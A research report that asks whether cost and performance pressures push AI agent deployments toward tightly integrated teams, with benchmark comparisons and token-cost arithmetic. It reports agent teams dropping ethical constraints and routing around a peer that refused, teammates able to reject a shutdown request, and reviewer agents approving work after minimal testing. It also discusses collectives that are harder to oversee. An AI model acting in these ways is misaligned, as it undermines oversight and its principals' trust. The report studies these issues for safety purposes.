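# Whether performance and cost pressures push AI agent deployments toward tighter integration

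## What does it mean for AI agents to be tightly integrated?

AI agents are language models that work in a loop. The model takes an action with a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and picks the next action until it finishes the task. Companies now often put several agents on one job, and whoever builds such a system has to choose how tightly to integrate them, meaning how far they share context, memory, control, training and goals. For example, the agents can all see the same text or each see their own, they can work with or without one agent directing the rest, and they can be copies of a single model or come from rival developers. A system can share a great deal in one of these respects and almost nothing in another.

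### One job, done by one agent and then by a team

Suppose a cargo bicycle maker wants a report on its market in Asia and Europe. The simplest way to produce it is with a single-agent system, in which one running copy of a model does all the reasoning in one continuous history. The agent searches for sales figures, reads the results, searches again, and then writes the report. The system appends each action and its result to this history, which the model reads before its next step. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write this as h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (action, observation), where h(t) is the history at step t and ⊕ means appending.

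Models read and write this text in tokens, and developers usually bill by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word. This ratio is approximate and can differ between models. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes a developer's estimate that one new model turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

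The text available to a model at a given step is its context, and the maximum length of that text is the context window. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and lists a size of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for most current Claude models. Instructions, tool descriptions, search results and the model's own output all take up room. A million tokens is plenty for a report on bicycles, but accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, which Anthropic calls context rot. When the agent starts researching Europe, its context still contains pages of Asian price lists that it no longer needs. But the context also shows that the Asian figures counted bicycles sold, not revenue, so the agent can look for European figures that match.

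An agent team is two or more agents, each with its own context, working on one task. Usually an orchestrator divides the work and assigns the parts to workers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product of this kind. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers, which search in parallel and send back their findings, and it decides whether the answer needs another round. For the bicycle report, one worker would research Asia and another Europe. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives almost the same example, market trends in the two regions, as a good way to divide work because neither half needs the other's context.

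The Europe worker doesn't have to read the Asian price lists, but it also doesn't see how the Asia worker counted sales unless the orchestrator passes that on. Anthropic had this sort of problem when its lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage. One worker researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. Longer instructions help, and so does shared memory, a store such as a folder, forum or database that several agents can read and write. Workers can save their full results there and give the lead agent only a reference, so that details aren't lost in retelling.

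### Five dimensions of integration

Shared context is the tightest way to pool information, because every later step can see whatever any part of the system has already read. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between a single agent, which keeps a unified stream of memory, and a team, which can explore several directions at once but loses some information when its agents compress what they know into messages.

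Shared memory is a looser form of integration, because an agent has to look for information and finds only what another agent wrote down. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), a survey of how developers manage what models see, distinguishes between systems that pass text from one agent's prompt to the next and systems in which agents leave notes in a common space and check it later. A second survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), describes a move from isolated memories towards shared ones. Shared memories reduced duplicated work but brought clutter, conflicts between agents writing in the same place, and a lack of rules about who may read what. With a shared folder, the Europe worker could open the Asia worker's notes, find the line about units and revenue, and skip the rest.

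Common control concerns who assigns work, who can overrule a result and who decides when to stop. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts a manager agent that directs the others with peers that interact directly or through a shared environment.

The amount of training that agents share ranges from least in teams that mix models from different developers, to more in teams of identical copies, to most in teams that are trained jointly. In joint training, developers train models in settings where they communicate with other agents and earn rewards for shared results. Copies of one model probably share habits and blind spots even if nobody trained them to cooperate, so a team of copies is already much more uniform than a mixed team.

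Common goals or rewards are the hardest dimension of integration to see in a diagram. Every worker on the bicycle report may have the same instruction to serve the client, but each sees only its own part. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams the same 12 tasks, ten in business consulting and two in software, each with a tension between profit and ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale of adherence to the developer's published principles. Part of that gap came from single agents refusing the job, but 2.27 points remained without the refusals. Workers in the teams reasoned about narrow sub-problems and dropped constraints that applied to the whole task. When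 one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Shen and colleagues stress that their claim is narrow, because they built the scenarios to bring out the conflict and do not claim that every model shows the gap.

AI agents can be tightly integrated on some dimensions and loosely on others, as with agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, shared context is low because each teammate has its own context window and does not receive the lead's conversation history. Shared memory is high because teammates use a common task list, and any teammate can message any other. Control is mixed, since the lead can assign tasks, but teammates also claim them on their own and can reject the lead's request to shut down, though the user can still stop them directly. Users can pick a different Claude model for each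 teammate, which slightly reduces common training.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied coordination among agents that could not communicate. In groups of ten, each agent proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of their group and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the agents have to take on different, complementary roles. Riedl then measured whether the agents' guesses jointly carried information about the group's next state that no single agent's guess carried. Groups with plain instructions showed some of this structure but little alignment with the goal. When Riedl gave each agent a persona and told it to consider what the others might do, the groups began to act as stable, goal-directed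 units. A few lines of prompt can therefore produce something like a common purpose without shared context, shared memory or a leader. The game is very small, however, and Riedl did not try to show that a group plays it better than a single agent would.

A collective is a group that acts, or is selected, as one unit, and it need not have a boss. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a behavioural test under which a group counts as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it does. Their example is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. The critic's only objective is to predict accurately how much reward an action will earn, and the actor picks whatever action the critic rates highest. Neither one maximizes the actual reward, but the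 pair behaves as a single agent that does. Because anything fits the description of an agent that values every outcome equally, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings. The test does not depend on how a group came to be unified, so it is useful for comparing teams whose members are connected in quite different ways.

### Merging agents and coupling them

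"Integration" can mean two different changes, which people often confuse. A developer can merge agents, replacing a team of agents with one that does everything, or couple them, keeping the team but adding shared files, direct messages or joint training. Both changes reduce independence within the system, but only coupling keeps a collective of agents.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) gives the clearest account of merging. It describes "compiling" a team of agents into a single agent by turning each member's role into a skill. Each skill has a short description that the model uses to select it, a set of instructions and, where necessary, an outside tool. On tests of school mathematics, programming and question answering, the merged agent used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half the time, and its accuracy was between two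 points lower and four points higher than the team's. The evidence is stronger for the savings than for equal quality, because the tasks were short, the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old, and the programming score checked only that the code was valid syntax. Merging also becomes less reliable once the skill library grows past a certain size, because the model increasingly chooses the wrong skill.

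According to Li, a team of agents can be merged into one without changing what it does only if the agents' exchanges fit into a sequence without loss, every agent works from the same shared history with no private state, and all run on the same model. The team must therefore already be tightly integrated in context and training. Anthropic's research system is integrated in neither way, because its workers have private contexts and, in the version Anthropic tested, a larger model led smaller ones. A developer could still replace such a team with one agent, but the result would be a different system. Deciding what to carry over is also difficult. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that giving a single agent a team's guidance about procedure raised its normalized score by 19.6 points on one measure and lowered it by 10.3 on another, for the same data-analysis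 problems.

Different pressures also drive the two changes. Merging makes sense when the overhead of repeating context and exchanging messages outweighs the benefit of dividing the work. Anthropic in effect recommends merging when it advises developers to keep work in one agent if separate agents would have to synchronize often. Coupling makes sense when the parts of a job depend on each other but merging isn't possible, because the job is too big for one context window or would take one agent too long.

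### Five standard layouts

Researchers usually compare teams of agents by who sends messages to whom. Kim and colleagues use five layouts, which *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) also defines in plain words. In the last column of the table, k is the number of steps each agent takes, n is the number of agents or workers, r is the number of orchestrator rounds, d is the number of debate rounds, and p is the number of rounds of discussion between peers. The formulas show how the number of model calls grows, but they don't give exact counts.

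| Layout | Message paths | The bicycle report | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | None | One agent researches and writes everything | k |
| Independent | Each worker to an aggregator | Workers never hear of each other; the aggregator joins their sections | nk + 1 |
| Centralized | Orchestrator to each worker and back | The orchestrator assigns regions, reads drafts and can ask for another round | rnk + r |
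| Decentralized | Every agent to every other | Workers swap findings and debate until they agree | dnk + 1 |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator to workers, plus some worker to worker | As in the centralized layout, but the Europe worker can ask the Asia worker how it counted sales | rnk + r + p |

Four workers taking ten steps each per round make about 80 calls over two rounds, while a single agent taking ten steps makes ten. When Kim and colleagues compared the layouts, they gave the single agent proportionally more steps so that the budgets matched. The results depended heavily on the task.

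A layout determines a system's message paths and much of its control, but little else about its integration. Kim and colleagues treat memory and specialization as separate design choices. An independent team of identical copies that never communicate can have more training in common than a hybrid team of models from three companies. A single agent is the result of merging agents rather than the tightest form of coupling between them.

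### The claim and the evidence that would bear on it

A more unified collective may be harder for people to inspect, divide or stop, because its plans can be spread across messages and files that no single agent's record contains in full. Separate agents, however, may be harder to keep working toward one purpose, as happened with the consulting teams. Existing research addresses the first concern. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats dangerous capabilities and goals that emerge only in a group as a distinct kind of risk, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence may first arrive as a patchwork of less capable agents with complementary skills.

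The claim at issue is that companies will not be free to choose looser collectives of agents, even where developers or customers would prefer them for safety, because commercial incentives will select for unified ones. Selection pressure here means any process by which people copy, buy or keep some designs more often than others because of how they perform, whether or not anyone intends the result. The idea borrows from a biological theory of how outside conditions can turn separate organisms into a new individual.

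For the claim to hold, tighter designs would have to outperform looser ones on the same budget, on at least some of the five dimensions, and deployed systems would have to become tighter over time. Showing that these pressures override preferences would also require cases where a company or customer had a looser option, favoured it for safety, and gave it up for speed or price. Strong sales of a tightly coupled product would not show this, since its buyers may never have wanted a looser one. Evidence against the claim would include loose teams of agents that do equally good work for less money, and customers who pay extra for separation without losing ground to competitors. A general shift towards single agents would also count at least partly against it, because there would no longer be a group of agents to integrate.

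## When does a team of agents beat one agent on the same budget?

A team of agents usually uses more compute than one agent, so a team may score higher only because of the extra compute. Researchers have to give both the same budget to find out whether using a team helps in itself. When they do, one agent usually does as well as a team or better. Teams mostly win on jobs that one agent usually fails and that split into nearly separate parts. They can also win on very long jobs, where one agent starts to lose track of what is in its context.

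### The Google and MIT experiment

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT released the largest controlled comparison in December 2025 and later extended it from 180 configurations to 260. Each configuration is one model working in one layout on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the five standard layouts on six benchmarks. They kept the prompts and tools the same and changed only the model and the layout, so the results concern control and message paths but not shared memory or joint training.

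The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models. Kim and colleagues report three of the lowest team scores only as percentage changes, so those figures are approximate.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 (centralized) | about 0.55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research on the web | 0.318 | 0.347 (decentralized) | about 0.21 (independent) |
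| Workbench | Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664 (decentralized) | about 0.56 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 0.522 | 0.511 (hybrid) | 0.444 (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.344 | 0.350 (independent) | 0.278 (centralized) |
| PlanCraft | Planning in a crafting game | 0.568 | 0.346 (hybrid) | 0.170 (independent) |

Central coordination raised success on financial analysis by 28 percentage points, a relative gain of 80.8%. In the crafting game, every kind of team did worse than one agent, and independent agents scored 70% lower than the single agent. On the other four benchmarks, the best team scored within about four points of the single agent, above or below. The average change over all the team results was −0.3%, but results varied widely between benchmarks.

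Closer coupling did not generally improve results. The hybrid layout, which connects agents most densely, did not come first on any of the six benchmarks. Independent teams, which are the most loosely connected, came last on five. But their aggregator only joined the workers' outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote, so this was a weak version of a loose team.

The budgets were also less equal than they sound. The single agent was allowed extra steps but averaged only 7.2 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, 27.7 for centralized teams and 44.3 for hybrid teams. The paper states that every system had the same number of reasoning tokens, but by its own efficiency figures a centralized team used about three times as many tokens per success as the single agent. The teams that lost therefore did so despite doing more work, and part of the gain in finance may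 come from the extra turns.

### Why financial analysis divides and crafting does not

Kim and colleagues compared records of individual runs to see where the difference came from. One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall, a building block in Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe (six pieces of diorite in a two-by-three grid), moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting agent was useful, because the recipe takes an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The others used up part of the budget on messages.

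The finance example concerned a merger. A single agent searched the news, skimmed the regulatory filings, and then spent turns three to seven following one lead after another. In the centralized team, one worker covered regulation and news, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. None of the workers needed another's results before starting. The bicycle maker's market report is similar, except that both halves have to count sales in the same way.

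Finance and the crafting game score 0.407 and 0.419 on Kim and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale of complexity, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. But the agents' messages were more useful in finance. The researchers estimated how much an exchange of messages reduced uncertainty about whether the team would succeed. The reduction averaged 1.4 bits in successful finance runs and 0.4 bits in failed ones. It tracked the team's advantage closely in finance but only weakly in the crafting game.

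Software repair should be easier to divide than crafting because a project has many files, but those files depend on one another. Kim and colleagues found only small losses on software repair for teams with some communication. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a much larger loss, with today's best coding agents losing nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Diyi Yang, the research's senior author, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence rather than coding skill. If Yang is right, the task doesn't fix the size of the loss, and training agents to cooperate could reduce it.

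### The 45% threshold

Capability saturation is the level of single-agent success above which adding agents tends not to help, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 45%. An agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves little for others to add, while the messages cost as much as ever. To find the level, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of agents, the number of tools, the single agent's score on the task and several measures of coordination. The threshold comes from two of its terms:

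0.040 × A − 0.236 × P × A

Here A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and P is the single agent's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Raising A by one unit changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236P. This change is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Adding agents raises the predicted score below that rate and lowers it above.

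The break-even point could lie well to either side of this estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The estimate is also close to the average single-agent score across the whole experiment, 46.6%, and might have been different with another mix of benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues tested the 45% threshold on software repair and command-line work, where it correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of cases. The published scores reproduce this figure, as 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark, if one compares the single agent with the best of the four team layouts. The exception is GPT-5 on software repair, where the single agent solved 65% of tasks and the best team 70%. However, each score rests on only 20 tasks, so that gap is a single task, and the typical margin of error is about 20 points either way. Picking the best of four noisy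 team scores also favours the team, which weakens the evidence that teams help when the single agent scores below 45%. In three of the nine pairs in that group, the best team solved just one more task than the single agent. The evidence that teams don't help above the threshold is more convincing, since none of the four teams beat the single agent in six of the seven pairs where it scored 45% or more.

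The statistical support for the saturation claim is weaker than it looks. The claim depends on the 0.236 term, whose p-value (the chance of an effect at least this large if there were really none) is 0.004 in the basic analysis. When Kim and colleagues allowed for similarity between results from the same benchmark, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The single agent's score by itself remained significant after this correction, but that only means that teams also tend to do well on tasks that one agent does well, which isn't saturation. The benchmark averages also contain exceptions. Decentralized teams did better than one agent on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and most teams did worse on command-line work, where one agent succeeded 34% of the time.

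In the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of their paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". This seems right, because the full equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores that the researchers held back from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only general ability, tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing.

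The equation is better at ranking layouts than at predicting scores, and it correctly identified the best layout for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer models on web research, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it always predicted that the hybrid layout would do best, and it was wrong each time. Even these models date from 2025, so the experiment includes none as capable as the ones companies now deploy.

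### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues use the name "error amplification" for two quite different numbers. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A(task) = E(team) / E(single), where E = 1 − the share of tasks completed

Across all six benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The researchers report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. Because no team can fail more than 100% of tasks, the ratio can't exceed 1.87 when the single agent fails 53.4%.

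Kim and colleagues use the trace-level measure to estimate wasted work. From the tokens in the run records, they estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause, with the single agent set at 1. Centralized teams score 4.4, hybrid teams 5.1, decentralized teams 7.8 and independent teams 17.2. The measure has no ceiling, since one mistake can send several agents down the wrong path for many steps. A team can also waste a lot of effort and still finish the task, or waste it on a task that one agent would have failed as well. Independent teams did not give 17 times as many wrong answers, though readers could easily conclude that from Kim and colleagues' January 2026 summary, which described the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

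Developers can still learn something about control from the ranking. An orchestrator that checks work before combining it catches mistakes, and agents in centralized teams left out earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Adding direct links between workers caused more misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures, which occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralized ones. For safety, a customer might also want the agent that checks the work to be separate from the one that did it, but these scores don't count that separation as a benefit.

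### What a handoff can lose

At Stanford, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more tightly and reached a simpler answer in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They capped the tokens a system could use for intermediate reasoning, not counting the prompt and the final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all without tools, on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets. These questions require a chain of facts, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a certain architect.

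Tran and Kiela built five kinds of team. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next. In the subtask design, workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time. In a third design, workers with different roles, including a fact extractor and a sceptic, each get the whole question. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticize each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer alone and a judge picks the best.

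With a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct over all models and datasets. The best team, debate, averaged 38.8%, and the worst, the ensemble, averaged 33.3%. The only budget at which most of the teams beat the single agent was 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens the single agent still led with 42.6%, but three of the five teams were within a point of it. The budget was an upper limit, and the single agent often used far less. On FRAMES with the Qwen model and the largest budget, the single agent and the ensemble both reached 26.3%, but the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens and the ensemble 5,571.

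Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the plain single agent 41.9%. The single agent scored 45.5%, close to debate, when prompted to consider several readings of the question first. The Gemini results are also less certain because Google's interface treats a thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit. In one setting, it reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens, while the visible reasoning was about 359 tokens.

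Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the message that one agent in a team writes for the next. M is made from C alone, and the data processing inequality then guarantees that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that holds C could always write the message M itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done with it. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher than the recipient's. If the Asia worker's summary leaves out that its figures count units sold, no amount of clever reasoning by the Europe worker will bring that fact back from the summary.

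The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context and that the message contains nothing that wasn't already in that context. A worker that runs its own searches brings in new facts, so the theorem doesn't rule out gains from dividing up research. It applies where one context could hold all the evidence.

Dividing evidence that would fit in one context can make a team less accurate than a single agent while using more tokens, as an experiment in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows. All five agents saw the same four clues pointing to a wrong answer, and each also saw two of six clues pointing to the right one. After debating, the team was right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. One agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. The agents mostly failed to mention clues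 that only some of them had, and all five disclosed their full set of clues in 6% of cases. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old, and stronger models may share more. Still, a gap this large favours shared context over messages between agents wherever the evidence fits.

### Voting without talking

Even when all the agents have the same information, a team's advantage may come entirely from having several attempts rather than from communication. A fairer comparison is with one model that answers the question several times independently and takes a majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies with this comparison in mind, including the two from Google and Stanford. In one of the nine, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five independent answers 74.7%.

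Eight of the nine studies compared teams with a vote or with a single agent on a matched budget, and teams scored lower on average in all eight. The mean gap across those comparisons was 4.2 points, but six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't represent the whole literature. The ninth study compared curves of accuracy against compute and found teams two points ahead.

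The main evidence for teams at equal compute on reasoning questions comes from curves of accuracy against compute. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents, in which several agents draft answers and another layer combines them. With each method at its best settings, mixture-of-agents gave the most accuracy for a given amount of compute. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that with Llama 3.1 8B, mixture-of-agents trailed voting by 7.2 points at equal token use. The disagreement may come from the models or the settings, and these results don't settle it.

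Kim and colleagues' independent teams did badly partly because their agents didn't vote on answers. With voting, agents that don't communicate can match agents that debate, and close coupling brings no advantage. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can help if agents start with different information, if an outside check such as a software test can reject bad answers, or if the agents run on different models that make different mistakes.

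The third of these is about common training, which Kim and colleagues examined by testing 13 mixed teams on web research. Most teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. Centralized mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. This suggests that developers gain little performance from mixing models, though the sample is small and only one team had models from different companies.

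### When one agent uses its context badly

Models don't make full use of a long context, so the single agent's guarantee can fail in practice. Tran and Kiela tested this by letting the Qwen model think, replacing some of its thinking text with random tokens, and then asking for the answer. With 30% of the text replaced, the single agent led the sequential team 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words produced a smaller reversal. Deleting words or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences produced none.

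The researchers corrupted the model's own reasoning and left the questions intact, although The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* described the input text as corrupted. The experiment is evidence that a team can recover better than a single agent from badly damaged reasoning, but it didn't test performance on long documents.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the effect of length by assuming that an agent becomes more likely to fail a step as the text in its context grows. Handing over to a fresh agent resets the context, but the handover note loses some information. In the paper's worked example, a fresh agent fails about 1% of steps. If one agent carries on alone, its failure rate rises to about 5% per step by the 22nd step and 19% by the hundredth, while the loss from each handoff is roughly 2%. A handoff is worthwhile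 once the failures it avoids outweigh the information it loses.

Anchan and Sen then tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, which had to keep the running balance of a ledger. Some entries reversed or released earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the agent had to find the amounts in its history or in the note. They measured the decay and the loss from a handoff separately, and used both to predict that a chain of agents, each handling five entries, would overtake a single agent at about ten entries. The chain won at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 entries), and its success rate was within nine points of the prediction each time. They did not test ledgers shorter than about ten entries, where they predicted the single agent would win.

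This kind of bookkeeping is as sequential as crafting a diorite wall, so a task being sequential isn't enough to make a team do worse. The crafting task took three turns, far too few for the context to decay, so the handoffs added work without any benefit. But agents that work one at a time and pass on a short note are hardly a collective. A single agent can get much the same benefit by summarizing its own history and continuing with a cleared context, with the same loss of detail.

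The performance lost in long contexts may also be easier to recover than it seems. In a pilot test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%. However, 25.5% of the responses left out the answer line requested at the top of the prompt, though most of these still contained the right number. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this without a second agent.

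The most striking gain for a team on a long task comes from a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues that Anchan and Sen discuss. GPT-5 had to work through investors' transactions buried in long price tables. It scored 57.0 with repeated answers and a vote. An expert then designed a team with separate extracting and calculating agents for each investor, which scored 96.5 and cost 16% more. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's design worked by keeping each investor's data away from the others, so the gain came from separate contexts and a good division of labour.

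### Do better models need fewer teams?

If teams mainly help where one agent fails, teams should become less useful as models improve. This is roughly what happens on a fixed set of tasks. In software repair, Kim and colleagues found that the weakest model, GPT-5 nano, solved 5% of the tasks alone and 35% in its best team. GPT-5 rose from 65% to 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75% to 70%. Longer useful memory should have the same effect. Anchan and Sen predict that each improvement in how models handle long contexts will let one agent do longer jobs without handing over.

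The researchers have drawn different conclusions about whether more capable models need teams. According to the journal title, capable models outgrow collaboration, but in January 2026 Kim and colleagues wrote that smarter models "accelerate" the need for teams, provided the layout suits the task. Their tests on newer models partly support the January view. On web research, GPT-5.2 went from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three have the same score on a general index of ability, so the size of the gain depended on how well each model did this task alone. Tran and Kiela also found that the penalty for teams did not grow with newer models. They tested five Gemini models with no limit on thinking. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team, and the scores were as close for most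 of the older models.

As models improve, people will probably give agents harder work, so better models may not lead to fewer teams. Once one agent can reliably write the bicycle maker's report on two regions, the company may ask for forty countries, with every competitor's filings and a forecast for each. A single agent would again have a low success rate on the new job, which would restore the case for a team. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tran and Kiela measured how customers' requests change, so this is a prediction, but it follows from the threshold, which depends on the task as much as on the model.

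A team helps with a hard job only if the job can be split up, as with the forty countries, or runs long enough for one agent's context to decay. Command-line work was hard for single agents, but most teams did even worse. The members must also be good enough at their own parts. With the expert's design for the investor task, GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6, because an agent that can't read one investor's table correctly isn't helped by having only that table to read.

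## What does coordination cost in tokens and money?

Comparing agent teams with single agents on equal budgets makes experiments fair, but companies that deploy teams usually pay more for them than for one agent. Anthropic tells developers to expect a team to use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The extra turns, messages and tokens are the team's coordination overhead. The cost of this overhead depends on how often the agents read the same material and on the price per token, which can vary 40-fold for the same model.

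### Where the extra tokens go

Every agent added to a team needs its own instructions and tool descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's tools for operating a web browser take up about 6,600 tokens. If the bicycle maker's report needs five agents with browsers, their tools would take up about 33,000 tokens before any agent opened a page.

Repeated exploration can cost much more. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form takes 125,000. If the Asia worker and the Europe worker both open the same paper on the world bicycle trade, the company pays for those tokens twice, and it pays a third time if the orchestrator opens the paper to check a figure.

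Agents also use tokens on messages and summaries. A worker has to write up its findings, the orchestrator has to read them, and an agent that checks the work needs to know what the work was meant to achieve. In one of Anthropic's experiments, separate agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed software, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic therefore advises developers to divide jobs by the context they need rather than by the type of work. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it has already read the code. A separate agent is still useful for running existing tests because it needs little background, though Anthropic warns that such agents often approve work after one or two tests.

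Separate contexts can also save tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a customer service agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a fault. The order history takes more than 2,000 tokens, and an agent that keeps it in context will reread it at every later step. Over 50 steps, that adds 100,000 tokens. A second agent could read the history once and send back the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

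Anthropic sees two good reasons to use a team of agents, besides protecting an agent's context: searching in several directions at once, and dividing up a large set of tools, since an agent with 20 or more tools often picks the wrong one. But a tool search feature, which loads tool descriptions only when needed, can reduce token use by up to 85% without a second agent. Anthropic has also seen developers spend months building teams, only to find that a better prompt for one agent worked just as well. The company sells tokens, so its advice to use fewer is fairly credible.

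### How rereading adds up

An agent reads more tokens than it writes. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, puts the final output at 5% to 15% of the tokens in agent work. The model rereads the history before each step, so the total number of tokens processed grows much faster than the history does.

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose an agent adds s tokens to its history per turn and takes T turns to finish. It reads s tokens on the first turn, 2s on the second, and so on:

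total read = s(1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ sT²/2

A single agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn for 200 turns ends with a history of 400,000 tokens, but it reads about 40 million in total because it rereads that history every turn. Four workers that take 50 turns each read about 2.5 million tokens apiece, or 10 million in total. The team takes as many turns as the single agent but reads a quarter as many tokens, because each worker's history stays shorter.

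This assumes that the job divides perfectly. If the workers each have to spend 50 turns on the same exploration first, each one takes 100 turns in total and reads 10 million tokens. The team's total reading returns to 40 million tokens, and the team writes twice as much as the single agent because it takes 400 turns instead of 200.

To find the general break-even point, let n workers each take T/n turns for their own share of the job and d turns for repeated exploration. The team reads as much as the single agent when

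n × s(T/n + d)²/2 = sT²/2

Cancelling s/2, dividing by n and taking the square root gives T/n + d = T/√n, so

d = T(1/√n − 1/n)

For 200 turns and four workers, d is 50, the highest it can be for a job of this length, since the expression peaks at n = 4. Sixteen workers break even at 37.5 repeated turns each. Each has only 12.5 turns of its own work, so the workers could spend three-quarters of their turns on repetition and together still read no more than one agent would.

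The formula makes large teams look better than they are. It leaves out the orchestrator, whose history grows with every report it receives. It also leaves out output tokens, which always increase with repetition and cost five times as much as input tokens at Anthropic's current prices. Finally, it treats every token an agent reads as equally expensive, although providers charge much less for text the model has already processed.

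### How caching changes the bill

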